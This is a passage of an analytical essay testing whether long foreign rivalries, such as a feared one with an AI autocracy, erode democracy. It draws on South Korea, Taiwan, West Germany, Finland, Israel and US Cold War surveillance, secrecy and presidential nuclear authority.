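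South Korea and Taiwan later democratised while North Korea and China still threatened them. Mass protests in June 1987 forced South Korea's military rulers to accept a direct presidential election. North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner less than three weeks before the vote, which went ahead. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and elected an entirely new legislature in 1992. It held its first direct presidential election in March 1996, even though China had fired missiles into the sea near the island before the vote.

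Defenders of the argument can say that the danger delayed democracy. It probably did, but it is hard to tell for how long, because Spain, Portugal and many Latin American countries were dictatorships until the 1970s or 1980s without facing a threat of invasion. Defenders can also point out that tension had eased by the late 1980s, when Taiwan began to let its people visit relatives in China. But both countries became much freer, while the threat fell only modestly. A persistent rival may slow a country's recovery without preventing it.

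Nearly four decades after South Korea democratised, its president still used the threat from the North as an excuse for martial law. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on 3 December 2024, he said he was protecting the country from North Korean communist forces. This persuaded too few people, and the National Assembly voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. V-Dem moved South Korea from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" for 2024.

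West Germany was a democracy from its foundation in 1949, so it is a better test of erosion than South Korea or Taiwan. The Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, and from 1972 the authorities screened applicants for public jobs, including teachers and railway workers, for loyalty to the constitution. The emergency laws of 1968 caused large protests, and a separate law that year let the security services intercept post and telephone calls. The 1968 laws also replaced powers that the Western occupying countries had kept, so they partly transferred power to an elected government.

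West Germans also resisted government secrecy. In 1962 the police arrested journalists at the magazine *Der Spiegel* on suspicion of treason after it reported on weaknesses in the country's defences. The public was outraged, the defence minister lost his post and the case against the magazine collapsed. The affair is usually remembered as a victory for the press, whereas a garrison state should have become more secretive after such a leak.

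Finland lost some political freedom in a way Lasswell did not describe, by accommodating a rival rather than competing with it. It had fought the Soviet Union twice, and after 1944 it tried to avoid giving Moscow a reason to intervene. Editors and publishers avoided criticising the Soviet Union. In 1958 Soviet pressure helped to bring down a coalition government, and in 1961 a diplomatic crisis with Moscow led President Urho Kekkonen's main challenger to withdraw from the coming election. In 1973 parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. Free countries that decided not to race an AI autocracy could face similar pressure.

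In Israel, security restrictions affected people very unequally. From 1948 to 1966 most Arab citizens lived under a military government and needed permits to travel, while Jewish citizens had competitive elections and a lively press. Parliament has repeatedly renewed the state of emergency declared in 1948. After the 1967 war, Israel ruled millions of Palestinians who could not vote for the government that controlled them. V-Dem scores the West Bank and Gaza separately, so Israel's score excludes them.

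Changes in Israelis' freedom only partly followed the level of foreign danger. The government ended military rule over Arab citizens in 1966, while its neighbours were still hostile. Yitzhak Rabin's government largely avoided new restrictions during the peace process of the 1990s, whereas Ariel Sharon's passed several during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. One of them, from 2003, largely prevented Palestinians from the occupied territories who married Israelis from gaining citizenship. V-Dem downgraded Israel from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" for 2023, after a fight over the powers of the courts that had begun well before the attacks of 7 October. Domestic politics seems to have caused more of that decline than foreign danger did.

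All five countries survived, so the sample is too favourable. South Vietnam also faced a communist rival and had American help, but it never became a stable democracy and the North conquered it in 1975. Nobody can know what it would have become if it had lasted as long as South Korea.

### Did American protection make the difference?

Perhaps these countries stayed or became free because another country paid for much of their defence. Countries under a stronger state's protection tend to spend less of their income on their armed forces, and may therefore face less pressure to centralise power. The United States kept large forces in West Germany and South Korea and promised to defend both. If the free countries in an AI rivalry had to defend themselves, these cases would make their chances of staying free look too good.

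This reply fits West Germany well but is weaker for Taiwan, which democratised after American protection became less certain. The United States stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1979 and ended their defence treaty at the start of 1980, though it continued to sell Taiwan weapons. Finland had no American guarantee until it joined NATO in 2023. Israel received a great deal of American aid, especially after 1973, but fought its early wars without American troops.

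Protection did not reliably produce freedom either. The United States supported South Korea's dictators for decades, and it had troops in the country when the South Korean army killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. But in 1987 the American government urged South Korea's rulers not to use the army against demonstrators. A protector's influence therefore depends partly on what kind of government it wants its ally to have, and a protector that had become less free might not care whether its ally was free.

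The main difficulty with these cases is that some country has to be the protector. In a rivalry over AI, a few countries would probably build the most capable systems, and their allies would depend on them. Smaller democracies might then remain fairly free while the pressure towards secrecy and central control fell mostly on the leading democracy. The closest historical comparison for that democracy is the United States during the Cold War.

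### Which threats do the most damage?

The evidence that foreign threats make democracies less free is strongest for threats to territory. A neighbour that might invade can unite politicians who normally restrain each other, and it makes a large army seem necessary. Distance should weaken these effects. A rival across an ocean can still destroy cities with missiles, but it is not about to seize a province, so opposition parties can more easily argue about how serious the danger is.

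Fear of domestic enemies may do even more harm to particular groups. Many of the harshest measures in South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Israel were used against citizens suspected of sympathising with the other side. The foreign threat gave officials a reason to treat ordinary opposition as treason. Finland was different partly because Moscow wanted the Finnish communists to operate freely, so suppressing them would have increased the danger.

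An entrenched AI autocracy would threaten its immediate neighbours' territory, so the studies of territorial threats would apply to them fairly well. Most other free countries would be farther away, and their governments would worry more about spies in AI companies, stolen models, cyberattacks and propaganda that appears to come from their own citizens. A distant rival whose agents could be anywhere is less likely to produce Lasswell's mobilised society than a permanent search for disloyal people, with engineers, immigrants and political dissidents among the obvious suspects.

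## What did the Cold War do to surveillance, secrecy and presidential power in the United States?

The United States kept its elections, rival parties and critical press throughout more than four decades of competition with the Soviet Union. But its government spied on citizens because of their opinions, made a whole field of knowledge secret by law, and left the decision to start a nuclear war to the president alone. The best evidence about the spying comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its staff read the agencies' files and questioned officials under oath.

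### Tests of loyalty

In March 1947 President Harry Truman created a loyalty programme that covered every civilian federal employee. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* lists separate programmes for the armed services, maritime workers and the staff of defence contractors. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checked names against its files. If it found something suspicious, it made a fuller inquiry and sent the results to a loyalty board. At first a board needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal. *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) lowered this to a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty, which in practice left accused employees to prove their innocence. They often could not find out who had accused them.

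The FBI could check any of about 2 million federal employees, according to doc.surf's *Executive Order 9835*. The encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* counts about 2,700 dismissals between 1947 and 1956, and another 12,000 resignations because of the inquiries. Together these are less than 1% of a workforce of that size, but they are a poor measure of the effect on everyone else. People who could lose their jobs over an old petition or a friend's politics had good reason to keep quiet. In 1950 Seth Richardson, the head of the Loyalty Review Board, told senators that the loyalty programme had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

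In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower changed the test for government employees from loyalty to "security," so a loyal employee could now be considered a risk. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail homosexuals. OutHistory's *U.S. President Truman Creates Loyalty-Security Program* reports that the government dismissed thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees in the 1950s and 1960s. The Civil Service Commission kept its general ban on employing them until 1975.

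Congress went further than either president had asked. It passed the Internal Security Act over Truman's veto in September 1950, three months after the Korean War began. The Act required communist organisations to register with the government. It also allowed the government, in an emergency such as an invasion or a declared war, to detain people it thought would probably commit espionage or sabotage. The Communist Party never registered, and in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not force its members to register, because doing so would incriminate them. No president ever used the detention powers. But the FBI prepared for mass arrests, and the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the FBI's list of people to round up in an emergency at one point held at least 26,000 names.

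### How surveillance spread to domestic dissent

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, provides the clearest example of a programme that widened. Truman created the agency in 1952 by a top secret directive, and Congress had passed no law defining what it could do. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* traces the agency's "watch lists" of names and phrases that analysts looked for in intercepted messages.

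In the early 1960s, other agencies occasionally gave the NSA the names of Americans who travelled to Cuba or did business there. The Secret Service supplied the names of the people it protected, so that analysts could spot threats against them. Both practices had some connection with foreign danger or violent crime, and nobody added American names systematically.

That changed on 20 October 1967, when an Army general asked the NSA whether foreign governments were controlling or influencing American peace groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official later remembered the request as unprecedented. The agency agreed the next day. In July 1969 it gave the work a charter and the code name MINARET. The charter no longer required any foreign connection and covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances".

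About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list between 1967 and 1973. The FBI supplied roughly 950 of them. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports, around a tenth of which came from messages between two Americans. The Church Committee found no evidence that the dissidents had significant foreign support or were under foreign control.

The NSA hid this work more carefully than it hid its legitimate intelligence. It left its name and serial numbers off the reports and asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. Most of the messages were personal and harmless, so the secrecy mainly kept Americans from finding out that the agency was reading their messages. General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in 1973, thought the restrictions had significantly reduced the value of the intelligence. He stopped distributing the reports that year, shortly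 before the attorney general told him that the lists were of doubtful legality.

Some of the messages came from SHAMROCK, under which three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams. The Army arranged it in August 1945. The companies' lawyers told them the operation would be illegal in peacetime, so the companies asked the attorney general for assurances that they would be protected from lawsuits. Officials renewed these assurances in 1947 and 1949 but warned that they could not bind later administrations. The companies apparently never asked again, and SHAMROCK continued until May 1975. The NSA says it originally wanted the coded telegrams of foreign targets. By the later years its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month and could select Americans' telegrams using the watch lists.

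The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose legal charter barred it from internal security work, began its own search for foreign influence in August 1967. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford appointed to investigate the CIA, attributes the operation, later called CHAOS, to presidential requests. The CIA opened about 13,000 files in six years, including 7,200 on American citizens. It told President Lyndon Johnson in November 1967 that it had found no evidence of foreign control over the peace movement. Johnson and his successor, Richard Nixon, saw each negative answer as a reason to look harder and kept asking.

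Besides watching political groups, the FBI tried to disrupt them and discredit their members through its counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO. Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO* dates the programme's start to 1956, when the target was the Communist Party, which did have ties to Moscow. The FBI added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the student left in 1968. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They told a Chicago gang leader that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. In a separate campaign against Martin Luther King, the FBI posted him a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

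Domestic surveillance produced little security. The FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of suspected subversives between 1960 and 1974, but the Church Committee found that nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the main laws that supposedly justified them. The committee accepted that some narrower investigations had caught foreign spies and prevented bombings. The FBI also investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, for 25 years, although it received a report in the first year that the group tended to avoid communists. Even if surveillance deterred some people who would otherwise have become dangerous, that does little to explain such a long investigation of this group.

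The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and the Army kept files on about 100,000 Americans. Still, most citizens were never individually investigated, partly because agents had to open and read the letters themselves.

### Information that is secret from the start

Information normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it is. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had released the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the usual reading, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design without seeing a government document could not legally publish it. The Act allowed the death penalty for disclosures meant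 to injure the United States.

In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian of science Alex Wellerstein traces nuclear secrecy to physicists who stopped publishing some results around 1940 because they feared a German bomb. The Army built secret laboratories and factories during the war. After Hiroshima, many scientists wanted to end the secrecy, and early drafts of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act put more weight on sharing information. Congress tightened the bill after news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Wellerstein also describes repeated fights within the government over what to release. Officials published a long technical account of the bomb project within days of the attack on Nagasaki, and they declassified a great deal about reactors in the 1950s to promote nuclear power.

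The government has rarely tested the born-secret rule in court. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

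Ordinary classification grew too. In 1951 Truman extended it from military and diplomatic work to civilian agencies across the government. In 1953 Eisenhower reduced the number of agencies that could classify documents. That same year, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court let the government withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. The Air Force said that the report would reveal military secrets, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, mostly described the plane's poor maintenance and the crew's mistakes.

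During the loyalty dispute, American codebreakers in a project called Venona were reading Soviet telegrams, which showed that Moscow had recruited sources in the State Department, the Treasury and the atomic bomb project. The government kept this evidence secret until 1995. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, argued that the public had therefore debated communist spying without the best evidence. Some people denied that there had been any serious spying, and others accused almost anyone on the left.

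### One person's decision

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman told the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. The Atomic Energy Act gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, and a National Security Council paper of September 1948 left the decision to use them to the president. Truman, a civilian, had taken power away from the military, whereas Lasswell had expected weapons that endangered whole cities to put soldiers in charge.

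Missiles made this power harder to check. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, which left a president only minutes to respond to a warning. No law requires a president to consult Congress, the cabinet or the secretary of defence before ordering a launch, even for a first strike. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Air Force trains missile crews to act quickly once they confirm that an order is genuine. When a trainee, Major Harold Hering, asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, the Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

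The president was not always the only person with authority to use nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly allowed some commanders to use them if an attack cut off contact with Washington. From 1962 President John F. Kennedy had electronic locks fitted to some weapons, partly to prevent unauthorised use.

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the American constitution. In his account, presidents learned from the wartime bomb project that they could run an enormous programme without telling Congress or the public, and their control of the weapon then made it seem natural to defer to them on all national security matters. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons remove two checks on a president's power to wage war. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a long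 war needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse to fight, but a president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people without the consent of Congress or the cooperation of an army. Her reasoning applies to any weapon that needs very few people to operate it, including the automated weapons that worry Amodei.

The strongest evidence against Wills is that this authority helped presidents so little in other disputes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from taking over the steel mills, although the country was fighting in Korea and he said a strike would endanger the troops. Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off funding. Nixon had to resign in 1974 while he still had sole authority over thousands of nuclear weapons. Presidents had also bypassed Congress before the bomb existed. Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Navy to attack German and Italian warships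 in parts of the Atlantic in September 1941, three months before the United States was formally at war with either country. A large permanent army and a deferential Congress explain the undeclared wars in Korea and Vietnam at least as well as the bomb does.

Wills can fairly reply that habits spread gradually and that Nixon's fall was exceptional. Still, the evidence fits Scarry's claim better. Congress has practically lost its constitutional role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but presidents have not gained similar freedom in the rest of government.

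### What the courts and Congress reversed

The Supreme Court began to limit the loyalty measures in the mid-1950s, while the Cold War was still intense. In *Cole v. Young* (1956) it restricted summary dismissals to employees in sensitive jobs. In *Yates v. United States* (1957) it ruled that the government could punish people for urging others to take illegal action, but not for teaching revolution as an abstract doctrine. The ruling effectively ended the mass prosecution of Communist Party leaders. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Court ruled against a system under which an engineer had lost his security clearance, and therefore his career, on the word of people he could not question.

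These rulings provoked a backlash. A bill to take several kinds of security case away from the Court narrowly failed in the Senate in 1958, and the next year the justices became more cautious and upheld the conviction of a teacher who had refused to answer questions about communism. The limits on open prosecution may also have encouraged secret methods. Wikipedia quotes the Church Committee's finding that the FBI started COINTELPRO partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings. The program began in 1956, a year before *Yates*, but the Court had already ruled against the government in other cases.

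Stopping the secret programmes took longer, because courts and voters first had to learn that they existed. In January 1970 a former Army captain, Christopher Pyle, revealed the military's spying on civilians. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI ended COINTELPRO the following month. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974, and the Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975.

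Congress had done little to find out what the intelligence agencies were doing. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, admitted that his own children had told him what the FBI was doing and that he hadn't believed them. The committee blamed presidents and attorneys general for failing to set limits, and Congress for seldom asking what its money paid for. It also found that the agencies had sometimes hidden improper activities from the officials responsible for supervising them.

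Substantial reforms followed. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines requiring the FBI to base full domestic security investigations on evidence of violence and crime rather than opinions. The FBI's open domestic security cases fell from about 21,000 in July 1973 to 626 in September 1976. Both houses of Congress created permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretapped people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and it could not treat an American as an agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects.

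The special court hears the government's side in secret, and in its first two decades it approved nearly every application. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Defenders replied that the Justice Department withdrew weak applications before the judges saw them. Both could be partly right, since officials who must sign written reasons may avoid the worst requests even if the judge rarely refuses. The Act did not cover most of the NSA's interception abroad, including the collection of foreign messages that happened to involve Americans.

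### Which measures lasted

| Measure | What happened to it | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Undone** | | |
| Loyalty boards | Courts and later rules narrowed them; background checks for sensitive jobs continue | Soviet spying and domestic politics |
| Emergency detention law | Congress repealed it in 1971 | Fear of war with communist states |
| COINTELPRO | The FBI ended it in 1971 | FBI interests and hostility to dissent |
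| MINARET and CHAOS | The NSA and CIA ended them in 1973 and 1974 | Presidents' worries about protest |
| **Made lawful under oversight** | | |
| Wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the country | Court orders since 1978 | Soviet and other foreign spying |
| **Still in place** | | |
| Born-secret rule and wide classification | Officials have released many records, but the system continues | Wartime practice, then Soviet rivalry |
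| Sole presidential authority over nuclear weapons | Bills to limit it have failed | Civilian control of the armed forces, then Soviet missiles |
| NSA interception abroad | The 1978 Act mostly left it alone | Wartime practice, then Soviet rivalry |

Almost everything in the first group ended while the Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival. This counts against premise 3 of the garrison-state argument, since a country can apparently dismantle some of these measures before the rivalry is over. Better relations with Moscow by the early 1970s helped, as did the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, which had destroyed much of the public's trust in the government. Recovery also depended on a few people who broke the law or risked their careers to reveal secrets. The main secret programmes lasted between about six and thirty years, and they could have lasted longer.

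The measures in the last group support premise 3, because they outlasted the Soviet Union. Secrecy did decline for a while. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification, counted about 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995, far fewer than in the 1980s. The count reached about 95 million in 2012, after the terrorist attacks of 2001 had given the government new enemies, although part of the increase came from counting emails. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons did not decline at all. Russia still had nuclear missiles, and presidents had little reason to give up the power.

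### How much of this did the Soviet Union cause?

Rivalry with Moscow explains some of these measures much better than others. Some began before the Cold War. The Church Committee dates the first of twelve illegal mail-opening programmes to 1940. That year, Roosevelt also asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. SHAMROCK started in the month Japan surrendered, so it grew out of the Second World War, and the Cold War gave officials a reason to continue it. This resembles the first route in premise 3, except that officials carried methods over from one emergency to the next.

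Domestic politics did much to shape the loyalty programme. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* says that Truman at first resisted it, fearing for employees' civil liberties, and that the Republican victory in the 1946 congressional elections was one reason he changed his mind. According to vLex, he hoped to prevent something harsher from Congress. His adviser Clark Clifford also blamed pressure from the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, who wanted more power for the bureau, and later said that his greatest regret was not trying harder to kill the programme. Soviet agents had worked inside the government, so some form of screening was probably unavoidable, but politics better explains why the programme covered every clerk and had such a low standard of proof.

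The foreign threat looks more like an excuse for surveillance when the targets were protesters. In August 1963 the FBI's own specialists concluded that communists had failed to influence the civil rights movement. The facts had changed little when Hoover told Congress soon afterwards that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important". Presidents of both parties asked for information about their critics, and agencies that supplied it could expect larger budgets and fewer questions. A 1977 Justice Department review, quoted in Kanka's *Project SHAMROCK*, blamed a 35-year failure by presidents and Congress more than it blamed the agencies themselves.

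The rivalry was still partly responsible. The largest protests were against a war fought to contain communism, and Cold War budgets had funded the agencies that watched the protesters. Officials could also justify almost any investigation as a search for foreign influence, because failing to find any did not prove there was none. They would have the same excuse in a long rivalry with an AI autocracy.

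The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons depended most directly on the Soviet threat. Truman originally claimed it to restrain his own armed forces, but Soviet missiles later left no time for anyone else to take part in the decision. That need for speed applies when enemy missiles are already on their way, so it cannot justify letting a president launch a first strike alone, a decision that could usually wait for Congress.

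## Why did the United States not become a garrison state?

American soldiers never took over the government during the Cold War, and most citizens never worked under military direction. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this to *anti-statism*, the distrust of government power in American opinion and institutions. The Soviet threat led the government to grow, but anti-statism limited that growth. The state became much larger than it had been in 1930 but stayed smaller than many influential people around 1950 thought the country needed to survive.

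Friedberg looks at how the government obtained money and soldiers, and how far it directed arms production, military research and the industries that supply them. He concentrates on 1945 to about 1961, when the main arrangements took shape. In each area he asks which other policies had serious support and a real chance of adoption. The main alternatives would all have required a stronger central state, and he tries to explain why each lost. This is a better test than comparing the United States with an imaginary dictatorship, although it depends on his judgement of which plans could have passed.

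Friedberg's explanation combines institutions, interests and ideas. Because the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, anyone who wanted a powerful new agency had to persuade both. Business and other groups defended their own independence. Opponents could damage a proposal by calling it "statist", fairly or not. He also thinks many senior officials sincerely believed they should limit their own power. He gives institutions and ideas the most weight.

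### Taxes and military spending

In April 1948, weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Congress cut income taxes over Truman's veto, showing its reluctance to pay for a large military. Two years later Truman's advisers proposed a huge military build-up in a secret paper, NSC-68. He held off on the build-up until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Military spending then almost tripled as a share of the economy.

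| Decade | Average military spending, share of GDP | High and low years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | About 10% | 5% in 1950, 14% in 1953 |
| 1960s | About 8.5% | 7% in 1965, 9% in 1968 |
| 1970s | About 5.5% | 8% in 1970, 4.5% in 1979 |
| 1980s | About 5.5% | 5% in 1980, 6% in 1986 |

The table uses federal budget figures. *Fortress America*, historian Victor Davis Hanson's review of Friedberg's book in the Washington Examiner, describes the share as below 10% throughout the 1950s and 1960s apart from occasional spikes. That slightly understates the share, which was above 10% for four years in a row in the early 1950s. But it trended downward while Soviet forces were growing. Western estimates of the Soviet share in the 1980s are mostly around 15% or higher, though nobody knows the true figure because Soviet prices and budgets were so unreliable.

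Federal tax revenue stayed between about 16% and 19% of GDP from 1951 to the end of the Cold War, which looks like a ceiling. But spending on pensions, health care and other domestic programmes grew far faster than military spending, which is hard to explain by distrust of government alone. It seems more likely that Americans were willing to pay for a larger state when they benefited from it, and that military spending had to compete with those benefits.

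### Conscription

In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to give every young man a year of military training. Supporters of universal military training argued that a large trained reserve would let the country manage with a smaller professional army. Many churches, teachers, farm organisations and trade unions opposed it, as did conservatives who disliked compulsion. Congress brought back a selective draft in 1948 instead. It accepted universal training in principle in 1951, but the House sent the detailed plan back to committee in March 1952, during the Korean War, and the plan never became law.

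Opinion polls in these years usually found that at least about two-thirds of Americans supported universal training, so public opposition can't have defeated it. The vote fits Friedberg's point about institutions better, because well-organised opponents could stop a popular measure in Congress.

The selective draft still gave the government considerable power. The United States had never conscripted men in peacetime before 1940, and it drafted about 1.5 million during the Korean War. But Hanson reports that the share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6% in 1953 to less than 0.5% by 1960, as the armed forces needed fewer men and the government granted more deferments. Draft calls rose again during the Vietnam War, when, according to Friedberg, the usual restraints were too weak. The draft ended in 1973, when the Soviet Union was close to the height of its military power. Like the dismantling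 of the loyalty boards, the end of the draft is evidence against the claim that emergency measures last as long as the rivalry does.

### Factories, weapons and research

After 1945 some planners wanted to spread American industry across the country so that a few atomic bombs could not destroy it. Local resistance defeated the most ambitious schemes. During the Korean War, Congress let Truman control prices, wages and scarce materials, but Eisenhower lifted the price and wage controls early in 1953, before the armistice. Members of his cabinet rejected later proposals for the government to direct industry. The government also rarely used high tariffs to protect arms makers.

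The biggest change was that during the Cold War the government bought a larger share of its weapons from private companies than ever before. The army had traditionally relied heavily on its own arsenals and the navy on its own shipyards. The government also often chose private companies' designs over its own. The M-16 rifle, for example, was a private design that replaced the M-14, which had come from a government armoury. Universities and private laboratories competed for much of the military research money.

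How much contracting limited the state is debatable. Hanson himself asks how private a company is when it depends on government contracts and employs retired officers to win them. The federal share of American research and development spending peaked at around two-thirds in the mid-1960s. Contracting kept officials from running factories and laboratories directly, but it also gave many firms, towns and universities a financial interest in more military spending, which pushed budgets up.

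### Did the limits help defeat the Soviet Union?

Friedberg also claims that the limits made the United States a stronger competitor. A more centralised system would have taken more from the civilian economy and worn out public support sooner. Because the government left more room for private enterprise, the economy stayed inventive, and voters tolerated a contest that lasted over forty years.

Technology is the main link between this claim and the Soviet collapse. In Friedberg's account, American advances in electronics and computing forced Soviet planners to move scarce scientists and equipment from civilian to military work in the 1960s and 1970s, which slowed the economy further. By the 1980s the Soviet military was so worried about falling behind that it went along with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which eventually destroyed the system. Friedberg cautions that the effect of American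 strategy on the outcome is knowable in principle but not yet known, because it depends on what Soviet leaders thought.

The Claremont Review of Books objects from the opposite direction that if pressure eventually broke the Soviet Union, more pressure in the 1940s and 1950s might have broken it sooner, in which case anti-statism prolonged the Cold War. The reviewer also allows that breaking the Soviet Union may have taken decades of attrition. More pressure would have raised the risk of nuclear war, and Friedberg credits the United States with never making Soviet leaders think that fighting at once might be better than waiting.

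It is fairly plausible that the limits helped the American economy, but much less certain that they decided the outcome. The Soviet Union also suffered from falling oil prices, a failed war in Afghanistan and nationalist movements inside its borders. Much of the American lead in electronics came from government money, since the military and the space programme were the main buyers of early computer chips. Friedberg's argument is stronger against state ownership and central direction than against state spending.

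The claim is also less reassuring about an entrenched AI autocracy, because free countries could not count on outlasting it. They would still benefit from a more inventive economy, but they would have to keep their restraints in place indefinitely, while the United States had to do so for only about four decades.

### How much of a national security state was there?

Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* (1998) is the best-known history of what the government did build. It covers 1945 to 1954 and takes its title from an Eisenhower speech lamenting the cost of the arms race. Hogan begins with the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, the National Security Council and the office of secretary of defence. He then covers the disputes over military training and budgets, and the rearmament that came with the Korean War.

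*The Early Cold War and American Political Development* (Grossman, 2002) describes Hogan's finding that officials worried constantly about creating a garrison state. They mostly agreed on containing the Soviet Union but argued about how to do it without ruining the economy or democracy. Hogan thinks the balance Truman and Eisenhower struck could have been much worse, but in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he lists its drawbacks: less money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, an increasingly "imperial presidency", higher taxes and persistent deficits.

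Hogan stops well short of calling the United States a garrison state. Grossman goes further and calls it a "civic garrison", with a powerful executive and security agencies that had so much discretion that they treated domestic and foreign enemies as one problem, though it was obviously not a police state. He also reviews Guy Oakes's *The Imaginary War*, a study of civil defence. Officials feared that Americans would panic at the prospect of nuclear war and refuse to support a policy that risked it, so they used social scientists' theories of emotion and advertising techniques to teach people to manage their fear. Lasswell had expected rulers to worry about morale in much this way, but these officials had to persuade people rather than command them.

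Friedberg calls this kind of history "incomplete and disproportionate" but does not call it wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Hogan compares the Cold War state with the country before the Cold War, while Friedberg compares it with the state that the threat might have produced. Hogan's comparison is the better starting point for asking whether a free country lost anything, but judging whether the loss was inevitable requires Friedberg's.

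Friedberg says he is not mainly assessing the Cold War's effects on American politics, law or culture. His book explains why the government didn't take more money, conscript more men or run more factories, but it doesn't cover the domestic spying of the same years. Anti-statism did little to stop that spying for decades. The programmes were cheap, few people knew about them, and Congress never had to vote on them openly. People usually don't know when a secret file is kept on them, so they can't complain to their representatives as millions of voters can about a tax or a year of compulsory training.

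Hogan may also overstate the Soviet Union's role. According to Neiberg (2026, *Book Review*), Andrew Preston's *Total Defense* traces the national security state to Franklin Roosevelt's domestic reforms in the 1930s. If Preston is right, part of what looks like a response to the Soviet Union extended habits the federal government had already formed.

### Eisenhower's warning

Eisenhower worried about a garrison state from the start of his presidency. In May 1953 he warned Americans not to "imitate the methods of the dictator" while defending themselves, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. His defence policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large armies. He thought the Soviet Union could win by frightening the United States into bankrupting itself. In December 1954 he reportedly told his military chiefs that if the armed forces and industry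 teamed up, they could "dictate the whole country".

The pressure increased after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Newspapers and politicians wrongly claimed that the country was falling behind in missiles. Eisenhower approved a larger budget than he thought necessary but resisted much of what his critics wanted, including a national programme of fallout shelters that an advisory committee expected to cost about $25 billion.

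Eisenhower gave his farewell address on television on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office. The National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* includes the full text. He said that three and a half million people worked directly in defence and that the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations. He accepted that the country needed a permanent arms industry, which it had never had before. But he warned of the "unwarranted influence" of what he called the military-industrial complex, and asked citizens to stay alert and informed enough to control it.

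Few people remember Eisenhower's other warning, which was about research. He feared that government contracts would replace curiosity in the universities and that federal money would dominate scholars. He also saw the opposite danger, that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy.

The speech is good evidence that leaders saw the danger, but weaker evidence that seeing it was enough to prevent it. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 1,000 weapons to roughly 20,000, and the military budget was only slightly smaller when he left office than when he entered it during a war. Some historians consider him a hypocrite, and others think advisers and Congress boxed him in. *Eisenhower for Our Time* argues more convincingly that he accepted the military-industrial complex as a necessary result of his own policy and grew more uneasy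 about its cost over time. He had been the most famous general in the country, and a president without that reputation would have found it harder to resist the generals and tell the public that the armed forces were asking for too much.

### Distance, allies and nuclear weapons

Perhaps the United States never became a garrison state because it never needed to. For most of its history, it had no strong enemy nearby. The political scientist Domin, reviewing Friedberg's book, gives this as the reason the country could develop for 150 years without a powerful central state. Bombers and missiles made it vulnerable to attack after 1945, but it still faced almost no threat to its territory, which seems to be the kind of threat that most damages free institutions.

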